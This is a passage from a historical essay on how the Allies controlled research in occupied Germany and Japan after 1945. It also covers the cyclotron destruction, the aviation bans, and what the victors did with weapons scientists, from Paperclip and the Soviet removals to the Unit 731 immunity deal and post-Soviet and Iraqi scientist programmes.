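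Stamm-Kuhlmann says that Law No. 25 essentially followed the British idea of leaving most research alone and controlling only particular fields. The bans were limited in this way, but every institute in the country still needed authorisation, and someone had to read the paperwork. The British experts had warned against such broad oversight. An officer looking for forbidden work on rocket fuel would have had to find it among thousands of pages about fish, textiles, cherry stones and floor tiles, and an institute doing such work was unlikely to report it.

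But the reports were useful for other purposes. By 1951 American officials could borrow the complete set from the CIA's library. German firms had some reason to worry about their trade secrets, because the US Department of Commerce had been distributing captured German technical data to American companies since the war.

### Four zones, one law

The Control Council made the law for all of Germany, but each zone commander issued permits and carried out inspections in his own zone. The British were the most relaxed. Karl Winnacker, who later ran the chemical company Hoechst, recalled that they approved new scientific societies and reopened old institutions fastest and "most generously". Colonel Bertie Blount, who became head of the British Research Branch in 1948, had a doctorate in chemistry from Frankfurt. When German chemists founded a new national society, Blount invited two English colleagues,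 who gave their lectures in German.

The British also saved the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's main organisation of research institutes, whose leaders had ended up in Göttingen. The society had to give up its imperial name. Sir Henry Dale, a British Nobel laureate, suggested naming its successor after the physicist Max Planck, and the Max Planck Society started in the British zone on 11 September 1946.

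General Lucius Clay, the American military governor from 1947, read Law No. 25 much more strictly. He did not mind individual institutes continuing their work, but he thought the society's central administration held too much power. Ten German Nobel laureates sent him a telegram in its defence. Clay assured Otto Hahn, the society's president and a co-discoverer of fission, that the search for scientific truth was "the undeniable right of all peoples". By February 1948 the new society covered both the British and American zones.

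This quarrel had little to do with weapons. Law No. 25 did not forbid a central research organisation, but its licensing powers gave Clay considerable influence over how German science was run. He was also following the Allies' broader aim of decentralising German institutions. Scientific associations gradually extended their membership to the French zone last, after the British and American zones merged.

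Although the Soviet commander had signed the same law, Edelstein heard from sources he considered reliable that scientists in the Soviet zone were getting money, supplies and encouragement, whatever their political past, while those in the western zones got nothing comparable. Physics Today's *German Science* (1951) reports that the Russians had systematically stripped laboratories in the east of equipment and trained staff. Both accounts may be right, since the Soviet authorities could have taken what they wanted first and then paid the remaining scientists to work.

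The competition also changed western policy. Hall (2017), in *Pushed into Pragmatism*, argues that the early Cold War forced Britain to abandon its moral mission towards German science and become far more pragmatic. Britain and the United States now wanted to keep German scientists from the Soviet Union and use as much of their work as possible for the West, which was hard to do while treating them mainly as a danger.

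### The lighter law of 1949

On 12 September 1949, the American, British and French military governors issued parallel laws to replace the old system in their zones. The American version was Law No. 23, printed in German in the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt as *Überwachung der wissenschaftlichen Forschung* (1949). An institute no longer needed authorisation for research on neither schedule. It gave notice once and then submitted a summary each year. Reports on the sensitive fields were due every six months instead of every four.

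The new law also stopped banning fundamental research merely because the equipment might have military value, although the occupation authorities could still take any measure they thought security required. The maximum penalty fell from death to life imprisonment, with a fine of up to 500,000 marks. Anyone who handled the reports had to keep them secret and use them only for supervision, presumably in response to German fears about trade secrets.

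The Allies also revised the lists. They removed ball bearings, ammonia and methanol from Schedule B, and moved shipbuilding from the banned list to the one that required permission. They added mass production of disease-carrying microbes and insects to the banned list. Nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets and jets stayed on the banned list.

Some of the new exemptions suggest that the old wording had caused trouble. Law No. 23 specifically allowed work on heat exchangers, ventilation, domestic heating and the circulation of liquids in pipes, all of which a strict reader could have treated as applied aerodynamics or hydrodynamics. The new law also resolved an inconsistency in the 1946 schedules, which had banned research on nitroglycerine, the traditional main ingredient of dynamite, while allowing research on industrial explosives with permission.

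The prime minister of each German state became responsible for enforcing the law, which meant preventing forbidden research, investigating, and forwarding the paperwork in triplicate. Bavaria gave the job to its economics ministry. This saved the Allies a lot of work, but a ministry responsible for reviving local industry had little reason to look hard for violations. The Allies kept the power to decide on permits and the right to inspect.

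### From the Occupation Statute to 1955

West Germany got its own government in 1949 but not full sovereignty. Under the Occupation Statute, which the Federal Register (1949) prints in full, the three western Allies reserved power over disarmament and "related fields of scientific research". They could demand information and check it. Their earlier laws stayed in force until the Allies amended or repealed them, and the Allies promised to codify the laws that were based on the reserved powers.

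The Allied High Commission, with one commissioner from each of the three powers, took over from the military governors that September. The Military Security Board, which had already been giving research institutes their code numbers, supervised research for the Commission. In November 1951 Physics Today still described the Commission's rules on what Germans could study as "a rigid list". By then German scientists could complain to a German government, but it could legislate in the reserved fields only if the Allies did not object, so it could not lift the bans by itself.

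The controls ended in 1955 as part of a bargain in which Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, agreed to contribute troops to NATO in return for his country's sovereignty. The Military Security Board closed, and separate limits on West German arms replaced it. Stamm-Kuhlmann notes that former weapons researchers then went back to many of their old projects. The sceptical British official had predicted this in 1945, but by 1955 the Allies wanted it to happen.

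### What the controls cost German science

German physics had suffered badly before the Control Council met. By Edelstein's estimate, Germans had won about a third of the Nobel prizes in the natural sciences since 1901, but the Nazis drove out Albert Einstein, Hans Bethe and many others. According to Physics Today, the loss of scientists who emigrated or died under the Nazis was especially damaging because nobody had adequately replaced them. The magazine also listed wartime isolation, Allied bombing and Soviet removals as causes of the damage, and mentioned the High Commission's prohibitions only at the end.

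Poverty then slowed recovery. German citizens could not travel abroad freely until 1951, and even after the 1948 currency reform, scientists had trouble getting foreign money to attend conferences abroad. When astronomers met in Zurich in 1948, their hosts had to pay the German guests' expenses from the border onwards. The state materials-testing office in Berlin was looking for ways to build with rubble. These hardships affected botanists and mathematicians as much as nuclear physicists, so Law No. 25 cannot have been the main cause of Germany's general scientific decline.

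The ban probably mattered more for reactors. Ritter says in *Big Science in Germany Past and Present* that West Germany set up its first large research centres after 1955, when the bans on applied nuclear physics, applied aerodynamics and rocket propulsion ended, and that the earliest centres focused on reactors. The timing suggests that the bans had been holding physicists back, but West Germany was also much richer in 1955 than in 1946, when it could not have afforded a large reactor even if the Allies had allowed one. The ban may therefore have held back reactor research only in the last few years before 1955, and small-scale nuclear experiments remained legal throughout.

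The bans themselves did the most damage in aeronautics. Unlike theoretical physics, the field had come out of the Nazi period strong, with rockets and jet aircraft that the victors were eager to copy. Law No. 25 then stopped nearly all applied work for the decade in which jets replaced propellers in the world's air forces. It banned inexpensive projects as well as expensive ones, so poverty is a weaker explanation here than it is for reactors. Emigration made things worse, but in this case the ban encouraged it, because engineers who could not legally work on jet engines at home had a very good reason to take jobs with the victors.

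### Less resentment than after 1918

The controls were at least as one-sided as Part V, since no German could inspect a British laboratory, but they caused nothing like the bitterness of the 1920s. Stamm-Kuhlmann argues that total defeat did scientists in the western zones more good than harm. After 1918 the Allies had built new international scientific bodies partly to keep Germans out, and many German professors responded with a defiant boycott of their own, which they kept up even after Locarno. After 1945 the western Allies felt responsible for the country they governed, wanted its help against the Soviet Union, and could not imagine a united western Europe without it.

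Germans had other reasons to be more compliant. They had seen what their last rearmament led to, and the occupation authorities could close a troublesome institute. German scientists still objected, as Hahn and the laureates did, but mostly over the fate of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. The British were meanwhile helping them found learned societies and renew their foreign contacts, which gave the scientists a reason to co-operate with the people who controlled their research.

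## Bans on nuclear and aeronautical research in occupied Japan, 1945–1952

Unlike Germany, Japan kept its government after its surrender, including the emperor, cabinet and ministries, and the Allies ruled through it. General Douglas MacArthur was Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), an abbreviation also used for his headquarters in Tokyo. His staff sent numbered memoranda through a Central Liaison Office to the Japanese government, which had to ensure that companies, universities and laboratories obeyed them. According to Tanaka's (2013) study of American policy on Japanese nuclear research, *原子力・核問題における特殊な日米関係の萌芽*, MacArthur was supposed to follow policies set by the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied countries. But the commission first met in February 1946, six months into the occupation, after the Americans had already imposed the main bans on research.

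Directive No. 3, of 22 September 1945, banned the production of weapons and aircraft. It also required every laboratory to report its work since 1940 and to admit inspectors at any time. In nuclear physics it banned only the mass separation of uranium-235, the explosive part of natural uranium, and of other radioactive materials. Read literally, it left most nuclear research legal.

American missions were then investigating Japan's wartime work. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported no sign of an attempt to build an atomic bomb and recommended allowing basic nuclear research under constant inspection. But according to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Yoshio Nishina had worked on a bomb project for the Japanese army until June 1945, when he declared it over and its resources went to a navy project. Still, Tanaka agrees that the research had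 progressed slowly.

### The destruction of the cyclotrons

Nishina worked at Riken, a Tokyo research institute with two cyclotrons, which use magnets to keep charged particles circling until they are fast enough to break up atoms. On 15 October 1945 he asked SCAP for permission to use one for biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy, and SCAP granted it two days later. In a further order that month, SCAP's Economic and Scientific Section limited the permit to biology and medicine (ESS 1945).

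On 31 October the American Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly ordered MacArthur's command to seize all equipment connected with atomic energy, detain the people who had worked on it and allow no research. SCAP's officers were no longer sure that Nishina's permit was valid, so they asked the War Department. On 10 November it told them to ban all such research and destroy the cyclotrons. In *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*, Low (2006) says that Nishina's request prompted the destruction. Nishina had followed the rules by asking first, and the result probably discouraged other scientists from doing the same.

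On 20 November Thomas Smith, an American naval officer, visited Kyoto University, where the physicist Bunsaku Arakatsu showed him the cyclotron. When Smith told him about the order, Arakatsu protested, without success, that the machine had no military use. On the morning of 24 November, army engineers started dismantling cyclotrons in three cities at once. They destroyed all four, including two at Riken, one at Kyoto and one at Osaka. Early reports counted five because soldiers at Osaka had mistaken another piece of equipment for a cyclotron. A press dispatch, Papers Past's *Wanton Act of Barbarism Alleged*, described marines with dynamite, sledgehammers and crowbars. The Riken cyclotrons ended up at the bottom of Tokyo Bay.

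Scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who had worked on the American bomb, called the destruction of Japan's cyclotrons "wanton and stupid". Time reported that they compared it to the German burning of the Louvain library and thought anyone who confused a research machine with a naval gun was unfit for authority. Compton, whose advice the army had ignored, wrote to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, that the destruction had badly damaged civilian trust in the military.

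The Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945) reported that MacArthur's headquarters said the order had come from a higher authority. On 15 December Patterson apologised and blamed a mistaken order. Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons, and somebody apparently took this to mean destroying them. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why nobody stopped the order, which contradicted the occupation's own instructions to exempt equipment suitable for peacetime civilian use.

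Australia also complained because it wanted the Allies to preserve Japanese scientific and industrial equipment until they had settled reparations. In *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*, Dean Acheson agreed with this principle on behalf of the State Department and promised to make inquiries. In January 1946 the department admitted that the War Department had acted without "the thorough consideration which the subject deserved".

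Destroying the cyclotrons did little for disarmament, because Japanese universities still had three Van de Graaff generators and a Cockcroft–Walton machine, which also accelerate particles for nuclear experiments.

### A ban that SCAP could not announce

On the day Patterson apologised, the Joint Chiefs sent a milder order. It ended the detention of scientists and let them back into their laboratories, but kept the ban on nuclear research and required regular physical checks and the seizure of uranium and thorium. SCAP was not allowed to publish this order or the one from October. Japanese physicists therefore knew only about Directive No. 3, which permitted much of what the secret orders banned. SCAP still had to rely on them to refrain from work that the directive allowed. In February 1946 Major Russell Fisher, a nuclear physicist on the staff, warned that SCAP had not yet brought nuclear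 research under control.

SCAP's officers wanted a clear rule that they could publish and that allowed basic physics. They had too few people to police a wider ban, and they needed the scientists' co-operation. One argument was that a ban only gave scientists a challenge to overcome, whereas shortages would stop most of the research if SCAP allowed it. Some officers also worried that Japanese scientists who had surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki would tell other countries what they had learned about the American bombs.

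The occupation also restricted surveys of the atomic bomb damage. *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945* (Mizukawa, 2024) describes a meeting on 30 November 1945 at which officials told Japanese researchers that all further studies needed permission and that they must stop printing their papers. Masao Tsuzuki, a professor of medicine, objected that survivors were still dying and that the research could help doctors treat them. The officials provisionally allowed field surveys from February to August 1946, but the collected reports came out only in 1953, after the occupation had ended. The restrictions had more to do with American secrecy than with Japanese disarmament.

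### The Far Eastern Commission bans basic research

In August 1946 the United States proposed that the Far Eastern Commission allow basic nuclear research and teaching in Japan under supervision. Historians had suggested this was meant to make up for destroying Japan's cyclotrons. Tanaka thinks the Americans mainly wanted consistent rules they could publish. They had agreed in April to let Germans do such research, although Germany had come much closer to a bomb.

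The other members were suspicious. The American delegate could not explain why his government was raising the matter, and withdrew the paper in September. The revised version, the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946), adopted the German law's definition of fundamental research and its limits on military work and on installations with military value.

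Australia's Department of External Affairs (1946) called separating peaceful from warlike fundamental research "an unrealistic approach". It also predicted that a test based on the size of installations would soon be out of date, because new discoveries would make production methods less elaborate. This was a good objection, but a test that needed revision every few years might have been enough for an occupation that lasted less than seven years.

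The Soviet delegate complained that the proposal would loosen the controls on Japan. The Chinese delegate recalled that the Japanese army had experimented on Chinese people. The Americans later let the researchers responsible escape prosecution. By January 1947 the United States had decided that reaching an agreement mattered more than any particular rule, since a joint decision would spread the blame. It drafted a new paper with Australia and China, two of the strictest members.

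The Far Eastern Commission adopted the paper unanimously on 30 January 1947. (Takako Ueta, in the chapter on Japan in Tanner's study, dates the adoption to 1950, which must be a mistake.) The text, which the Australian Embassy in Washington (1947) had cabled home, banned all research on atomic energy "of either a fundamental or applied nature". Japan could mine and refine radioactive materials only for approved purposes, such as radium for medicine. SCAP avoided issuing a new directive and asked Washington again to allow basic research, but Washington did not reopen the question. The ban lasted until the peace treaty took effect on 28 April 1952.

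In practice, SCAP did not stop all nuclear work. A photograph in NC State University Libraries' *Dr. Yoshio Nishina with the arrival of the Radioisotope, April, 1950* (2023) shows that Nishina could receive radioactive material while the ban was in force. Theoretical physics did well. Sin-itirō Tomonaga's weekly seminar in a ruined Tokyo campus attracted about thirty young researchers, and Hideki Yukawa won the Nobel Prize in 1949. Low attributes the early emphasis on theory to poverty as well as the prohibitions. Physicists could do theory without money, and the Americans evidently did not treat it as a threat.

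### A country without aircraft

The aviation ban went further than anything the Allies had tried in Germany, and it closed the gap that had let Germans fly gliders under the Nine Rules. On 18 November 1945, SCAP (1945) ordered the Japanese government to dissolve every airline and every company involved in pilot training by the end of the year, and to submit a register of their engineers, researchers, pilots and instructors. After that, no Japanese citizen could own an aircraft, an engine or any aeronautical research equipment, "including working models". The government also had to stop all teaching and research on aerodynamics or anything else related to aircraft or balloons.

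The ban on aeronautics was also too broad, since engineers need aerodynamics for much besides aircraft. In June 1946 SCAP replaced it with a ban on research and "organized instruction" aimed at designing, making or operating aircraft (SCAP, 1946). A professor could presumably now teach how air flows round a bridge. The new rule was more sensible but harder to check, because an inspector had to judge the purpose of a lecture instead of its title. SCAP was still expanding its list of aviation and weapons sites that September, when it included the Aeronautical Research Institute at Tokyo's Imperial University (SCAP, 1946).

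The Japan Times' *Up up and away* (2007) notes that the ban on civil flying, aircraft research and manufacturing lasted for the whole occupation. Many aircraft engineers moved to other industries. Tadanao Miki, who had designed a rocket-powered suicide plane for the navy, joined the national railways' research institute and later helped streamline high-speed trains. The ban could stop Japan from building aircraft, but the engineers kept skills they could use again once it ended.

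### Reports, visits and Harry Kelly

Laboratories first had to report to SCAP every month, then twice a year from May 1946, and once a year under a directive of May 1949. On the form in SCAP (1949), they had to list their staff numbers, floor area, equipment, spending and sources of income. Scientists also had to describe every project they had finished, abandoned or planned, and give their reasons for abandoning any. Filing the report automatically authorised a laboratory to continue any work that no directive banned. In Germany the Allies had to decide thousands of applications, which the occupation of Japan avoided through this rule.

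An internal note attached to the 1949 directive called reports and "occasional inspections" the most practical form of surveillance. It added that the scientists' excellent co-operation over three years had made close surveillance unnecessary. SCAP judged this co-operation partly from the scientists' own reports, so the argument is a little circular. But there was no Japanese army left to pay for secret research, and few laboratories could have afforded it. Low says Nishina's research programme was the only one that SCAP's objections ended.

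After the embarrassment over the cyclotrons, SCAP needed people who understood physics, and in January 1946 it brought in Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox, who had worked on radar at MIT. They had not worked on the Manhattan Project, so they could not give away its secrets. Fox left after eight months, but Kelly stayed for four years. SNAC, an online guide to archives, has a summary of Kelly's recorded memories that refers to "self policing" by Japanese scientists. The summary also mentions a cyclotron at Riken that was not destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

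Kelly's job included surveillance, and the Americans kept a register of people with nuclear knowledge and watched them. But he also worked with Nishina to save Riken when SCAP was breaking up the industrial combines to which Riken belonged, and he helped Japanese physicists get to the United States. He was instrumental in founding the Science Council of Japan. Ito's *Transnational scientific advising* connects the council's origins with a visit by an American scientific delegation in 1947. Scientists who wanted an American visa or a working institute had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Kelly, whereas the Control Commission in Germany had offered no comparable incentive.

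### Why the peace treaty had no inspectors

The Americans originally planned long-term controls. In June 1946 the State Department circulated a draft treaty under which four powers would keep Japan disarmed. Japanese diplomats noted that their country would not be a party to it, and so would be giving the four powers a "blank check".

By October 1948 American policy called for a treaty "as brief, as general, and as nonpunitive as possible". American officials now worried more about Soviet power than about Japan, and after the Communist victory in China and the outbreak of the Korean War they wanted Japan armed. John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the treaty, proposed in September 1950 to put no limits on Japanese rearmament. Ueta says that the State Department was also trying to avoid another Versailles. This concern probably made the policy easier to defend, but the Americans already knew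 about Versailles in 1946, when they proposed the opposite.

Australia wanted the peace treaty to limit the size and weapons of Japan's forces, and to require that arms imports be supervised and surplus shipyards destroyed. It gave way in return for the ANZUS pact, an American security guarantee for Australia and New Zealand signed on 1 September 1951. A week later 49 countries signed the peace treaty at San Francisco, without the Soviet Union or either Chinese government. The same day, Japan and the United States signed a security pact that allowed American forces to stay.

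### Article 9 and Japan's own limits

Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war and the possession of "war potential", is stricter than anything in Part V of the Treaty of Versailles. Japan had little choice about it, since MacArthur's staff drafted the constitution in 1946. In July 1950 MacArthur ordered Japan to create a National Police Reserve, which grew into the Self-Defence Forces. Japanese governments held that Article 9 allowed the minimum strength needed for self-defence, but not intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers or offensive aircraft carriers.

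They added other limits later:

- A law of 1953 required government permission to make weapons.
- Rules of 1967 banned arms exports to Communist countries, countries under United Nations arms embargoes and countries at war or close to it. The government extended the restraint in 1976.
- Also in 1967, the prime minister promised that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country.
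- Until 1986, governments kept defence spending below 1 per cent of national product.

Japan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, which subjected its nuclear plants to international inspection on the same terms as other states without nuclear weapons. No foreign inspectors monitored Japan's other military restrictions, and its governments could change them openly. They made an exception to the arms export rules for the United States in 1983 and dropped the defence spending ceiling in 1987. They replaced the export rules in 2014, and in 2022 they decided to raise defence and related spending to 2 per cent of GDP by 2027.

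### Restraint or American protection

Japan's reluctance to rearm was real. When Dulles pressed Shigeru Yoshida, the prime minister, to rearm in January 1951, Yoshida answered that it would ruin the economy. His officials added that the public might not support it and that neighbouring countries still feared Japanese aggression. A government that was only waiting for the occupation to end would have agreed gladly. After Japan dropped its 1 per cent ceiling on defence spending, spending peaked at 1.013 per cent in 1988 and was back below 1 per cent by 1990, which also suggests that its restraint did not depend on the rule.

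But Yoshida's government was also ready to accept any American military demand in a separate security pact. It could keep its army small because it expected the Americans to defend Japan, and Ueta herself says this protection made the self-imposed limits possible. Seeckt had no such protector in the 1920s, when Poland and France both had far larger armies than his. The alliance probably explains most of the difference between the two countries, although it can't explain why Japan armed less than its ally wanted.

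Japan's limits are weak evidence that self-imposed rules last longer than those imposed by victors. Its ban on possessing nuclear weapons has already lasted far longer than Part V of the Treaty of Versailles did, but Japanese governments loosened other rules when they felt less safe, even with the American alliance in place. Because Japan wrote its own rules, it could change them openly, whereas Germany under Part V had to ask its former enemies or cheat. Japan has never had to keep its limits without American protection, so nobody knows whether it would.

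## What victors did with weapons scientists

A disarmed country keeps what its scientists know unless the victors also do something about the scientists. Yoshio Nishina still knew how to build a cyclotron after American soldiers sank his in Tokyo Bay. After 1945 the victors left most scientists at home, but they imprisoned some, hired some, deported some, and spared others a trial in return for their data.

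The Allies soon worried more about what these scientists might do for a rival than about what they might do for Germany or Japan. From early 1946, according to Stamm-Kuhlmann, Britain and the United States gave absolute priority to keeping German researchers away from the Soviet Union.

### Why documents were not enough

The Western Allies first tried to collect German technology through documents and written reports. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan 2014) compares the American, British and French efforts. By June 1946 the American agency in charge had processed more than 29,000 reports and confiscated 55 tons of documents. Britain sent about 10,000 investigators, many from private industry, to visit German factories and write reports on what they saw, which any British firm could read.

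British firms soon complained that they could not use the reports. The textile company Courtaulds had sent a team to an I.G. Farben plant at Dormagen, but still could not build its own plant without information that only the Dormagen technicians had. An official at the Ministry of Fuel and Power thought few reports, if any, contained enough for a firm to introduce a German process. The chemical manufacturers' association wrote that "much of the 'know how' is impossible to put into words".

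Scholars now call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. A drawing can give the dimensions of a rocket engine, but probably not which welds tend to crack or what a pump sounds like just before it fails.

The head of the American effort envied the British reports, and the Soviet embassy bought every one, at an estimated cost of $400,000 a year. But in March 1947 *Pravda* called the reports valueless because they left out too much, and British officials had been saying much the same in private.

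Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, chaired the panel that recruited Germans for British civilian industry. He argued in December 1945 that employing German experts was far more useful than interrogating them. He also thought their knowledge would survive however many factories the Allies dismantled. A French government report of March 1946 claimed that moving a scientist abroad made him "practically sterile", because he lost the colleagues and contacts he depended on.

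The French report exaggerated the importance of colleagues, but they did matter. The German navy understood this in 1922, when it paid to keep its submarine designers together in the Netherlands. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the V-2, did well in the United States partly because more than a hundred of his colleagues went with him.

### Ten physicists at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946, Britain held ten German nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. British intelligence treated them well and hid microphones in their rooms to learn how close Germany had come to an atomic bomb. According to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*, a study of German scientists in the Soviet Union, Britain also wanted to keep them out of Soviet reach.

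The recordings showed that Germany had not been close to building a bomb. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it, and it became clear that he had never properly worked out how much uranium a bomb needed. Eight days later he gave the others a much better explanation of how such a bomb could work, probably helped by knowing that somebody had built one.

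Britain then sent the ten men back to western Germany, where the occupation authorities could watch them and Law No. 25 soon banned applied nuclear research. Holding them had taken little effort and kept ten important scientists from a rival for six months. But the Soviet Union had already found others, including Manfred von Ardenne and Nikolaus Riehl, who worked on its atomic project.

### Paperclip and its British and French counterparts

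The American recruitment programme, which became known as Paperclip, began in the summer of 1945 with short contracts. In September 1946 President Harry Truman approved a larger version that let recruits bring their families and eventually settle. By the end of the 1950s, about 1,600 specialists had come to the United States.

O'Reagan cites a French minister's report that France had brought in about 800 technical personnel by November 1946. France hired at least 123 technicians from Peenemünde, the V-2 research centre, and at least some of them were among the 800. Britain ran separate schemes for defence research and civilian industry, and probably hired a few hundred people. Mick says the Western Allies took only a few hundred specialists altogether, which must be too low unless he means leading experts.

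Officials in each country cited the other countries' recruiting to argue for more of their own. In March 1946 an American committee warned that the Russians were recruiting aggressively and that the French were offering lucrative contracts. In June a State Department official reported that the Americans had caught the French "red-handed" taking scientists from the American zone. The Western Allies also jailed a V-weapons researcher, Herman Ehrenspeck, who had threatened to go to the French zone rather than hand over his papers.

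Recruitment was not always voluntary. American troops initially occupied Thuringia, which was due to become part of the Soviet zone, and the Western powers removed documents and specialists before the Soviets arrived. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*, they pressured some specialists by detaining them first.

Paperclip was very successful for the United States. Von Braun's team developed the army's Redstone missile and later the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. But the Americans had to overlook a lot in the scientists' pasts. According to research that Mick cites, Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V programme, had requested concentration camp prisoners for V-2 production. Thousands of these prisoners died. Rudolph left the United States in 1984 under an agreement that spared him a court case.

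Paperclip was also an odd way to enforce disarmament. When General Clay praised the peaceful search for truth in his April 1947 letter to Hahn, German arms experts were already building rockets and jet fighters for the great powers in East and West, as Stamm-Kuhlmann points out.

### The removals of October 1946

The Soviet Union at first left its German experts in Germany. They restarted V-2 work in Thuringia under Soviet officers, and the arrangement worked well. Mick says the rocket researchers there had better working conditions in 1946 than their rivals in the United States. Their leader, Helmut Gröttrup, had more influence over his work than von Braun had over his.

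But the Soviet Union had agreed with the other occupying powers to close down Germany's war industry. American intelligence analysts thought Moscow moved the work because it feared being accused of breaking this agreement. If so, an arms control rule helped push German rocket expertise into the Soviet Union.

On the night of 21 to 22 October 1946, Soviet troops put about 2,300 specialists and their families on trains. A CIA report describes the removals from a factory in Sömmerda, in Thuringia. The security police watched the men's apartments, then took the men by truck to a railway siding with their families, furniture and household goods. They also forced a few secretaries to go. The workers left behind worked more slowly, and more of them asked to leave their jobs.

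Estimates of the operation's size vary. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* gives 2,200 names on the Soviet target list, close to Mick's figure for the operation, and a planned total of 6,000 to 7,000 people including families. O'Reagan, following an earlier historian, gives 10,000 to 15,000 scientific and technical personnel. That looks much too high for the specialists alone; Mick counts about 3,000 experts taken to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947.

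The Soviets paid the German scientists well but kept them away from Soviet colleagues, partly for secrecy. Gröttrup's group lived on Gorodomlia, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. They helped reconstruct the V-2 and proposed new designs, but Soviet engineers built the rockets.

At first many of the Germans worked hard because they expected to go home when they finished, but the Soviet authorities then gave them new targets. By about 1949 many of the leading experts had stopped suggesting anything new, and Gröttrup and most of his group refused to work on an anti-aircraft system. Those who agreed to work on it got home several years later than those who refused, which gave the Germans a good reason not to be useful. Courts jailed the organisers of one half-day strike for 25 years, but this was exceptional. As Mick says, a dictatorship can't simply order people to be creative, because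 nobody can tell whether a scientist who suggests nothing has no ideas or is withholding them.

Some still worked hard. Ferdinand Brandner, an aircraft engine designer and ardent Nazi, drove his department to develop a turboprop that led to the engine of the Tu-95 bomber. But isolation gradually made most of the Germans' knowledge outdated. The Soviets then kept the leading scientists for another one to five years, until the scientists' knowledge of Soviet research was outdated too.

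### The Unit 731 bargain

Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria that developed biological weapons. Under General Shiro Ishii, its staff infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases and dissected some of them alive. Historians usually estimate that at least 3,000 people died in its experiments, and many more in its attacks on Chinese towns.

American investigators started questioning the unit's members in 1945 but did not learn the details of the human experiments until 1947. By then the Soviet Union, which had captured some of the unit's staff, was asking to question Ishii. He wanted immunity before he said more. American officials decided to keep his information in intelligence channels and not use it for war crimes trials. A trial would have made the results public, including to the Soviets.

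The investigators dealt directly with Ishii and a few dozen others, but in practice the bargain protected nearly everyone from the unit who had returned to Japan. The Americans received autopsy reports and thousands of tissue slides. They were enthusiastic about this material, but it probably did little for their own biological weapons programme, because that was already larger and technically better than Ishii's.

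Several of Unit 731's doctors went on to successful careers in Japanese medicine and business. The Soviet Union tried twelve of its Japanese prisoners at Khabarovsk in December 1949 and convicted them all. Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda, although much of the evidence was true.

The bargain over Japan's biological weapons programme was the worst the victors made. It neither destroyed the knowledge nor punished the people who had it. Disarmament did not require a bargain, because the programme had already ended with the surrender and the loss of Manchuria.

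### Scientists who stayed at home

Most German scientists stayed in Germany. Under Law No. 25, the Allies registered them, but past weapons work did not bar them from research. This policy affected far more people than Paperclip and the Soviet removals combined, and it was sensible because an unemployed weapons scientist is easy to recruit. Heinz Barwich, a physicist who went to the Soviet Union in 1945, explained his decision by saying that he was 33, with three small children, a fourth on the way and no job.

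But a register only shows where people say they work. France also placed young French researchers in German laboratories, officially to train but also to find out what the Germans were doing. The Germans saw them as agents of the occupation and told them very little. By October 1947 the French had concluded that the trainees were useless for control, although the placements may have helped the two countries cooperate later.

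Registration did not keep people in Germany either. Kurt Tank, the designer of the Focke-Wulf 190 fighter, left for Argentina in 1947 with many of his former staff and built a jet fighter there. He later designed another in India.

### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, tens of thousands of its weapons scientists were paid little or not paid at all. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. No victor could detain these people or ban their research. Instead, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

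The Moscow centre began funding projects in 1994. Teams of former weapons scientists proposed civilian research, their own governments approved the proposals, and foreign governments decided whether to fund them. The centre paid the scientists directly and free of tax, so that their institutes could not keep the money. Over two decades it spent more than $800 million on projects that involved some 70,000 people. Russia had joined voluntarily and was free to leave, which it did in 2015.

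There is some evidence that Western grants to Russian scientists worked. The American researchers Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists in the early 2000s. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, but those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The survey measured only what scientists said they would do, and those who applied for grants may have been less interested in working in those countries to begin with. American auditors also found that a related US Energy Department programme had paid many people who did not claim any weapons experience.

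The centres did not stop every scientist from helping other countries. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with high explosives between about 1996 and 2002. A member state told the agency that he had worked in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Still, very few former Soviet weapons scientists are known to have helped countries like Iran, though many were poor enough to be tempted. The Russian government deserves part of the credit, since it did not want them to leave either.

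### Iraq after 2003

The Americans were slow to apply this experience in Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, the occupation authority barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs, which shut out many experienced scientists. American forces also detained several of the best-known weapons scientists, which probably discouraged others from coming forward.

The State Department announced a programme to move Iraqi weapons scientists into civilian work only in December 2003, eight months after the fall of Baghdad. The programme started with $2 million and was expected to cost about $20 million over two years. A new Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry in Baghdad paid monthly stipends to probably 100 to 200 people and was supposed to find them civilian jobs.

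The stipends gave some scientists an income, but the centre seems to have created few lasting jobs. Iraq had little money for research, and a scientist who visited an American-funded office risked being murdered as a collaborator. Many educated Iraqis left the country as the violence grew. There is little public evidence that Iraq's leading weapons scientists went to work for other governments, but a programme this small probably did little to prevent it.

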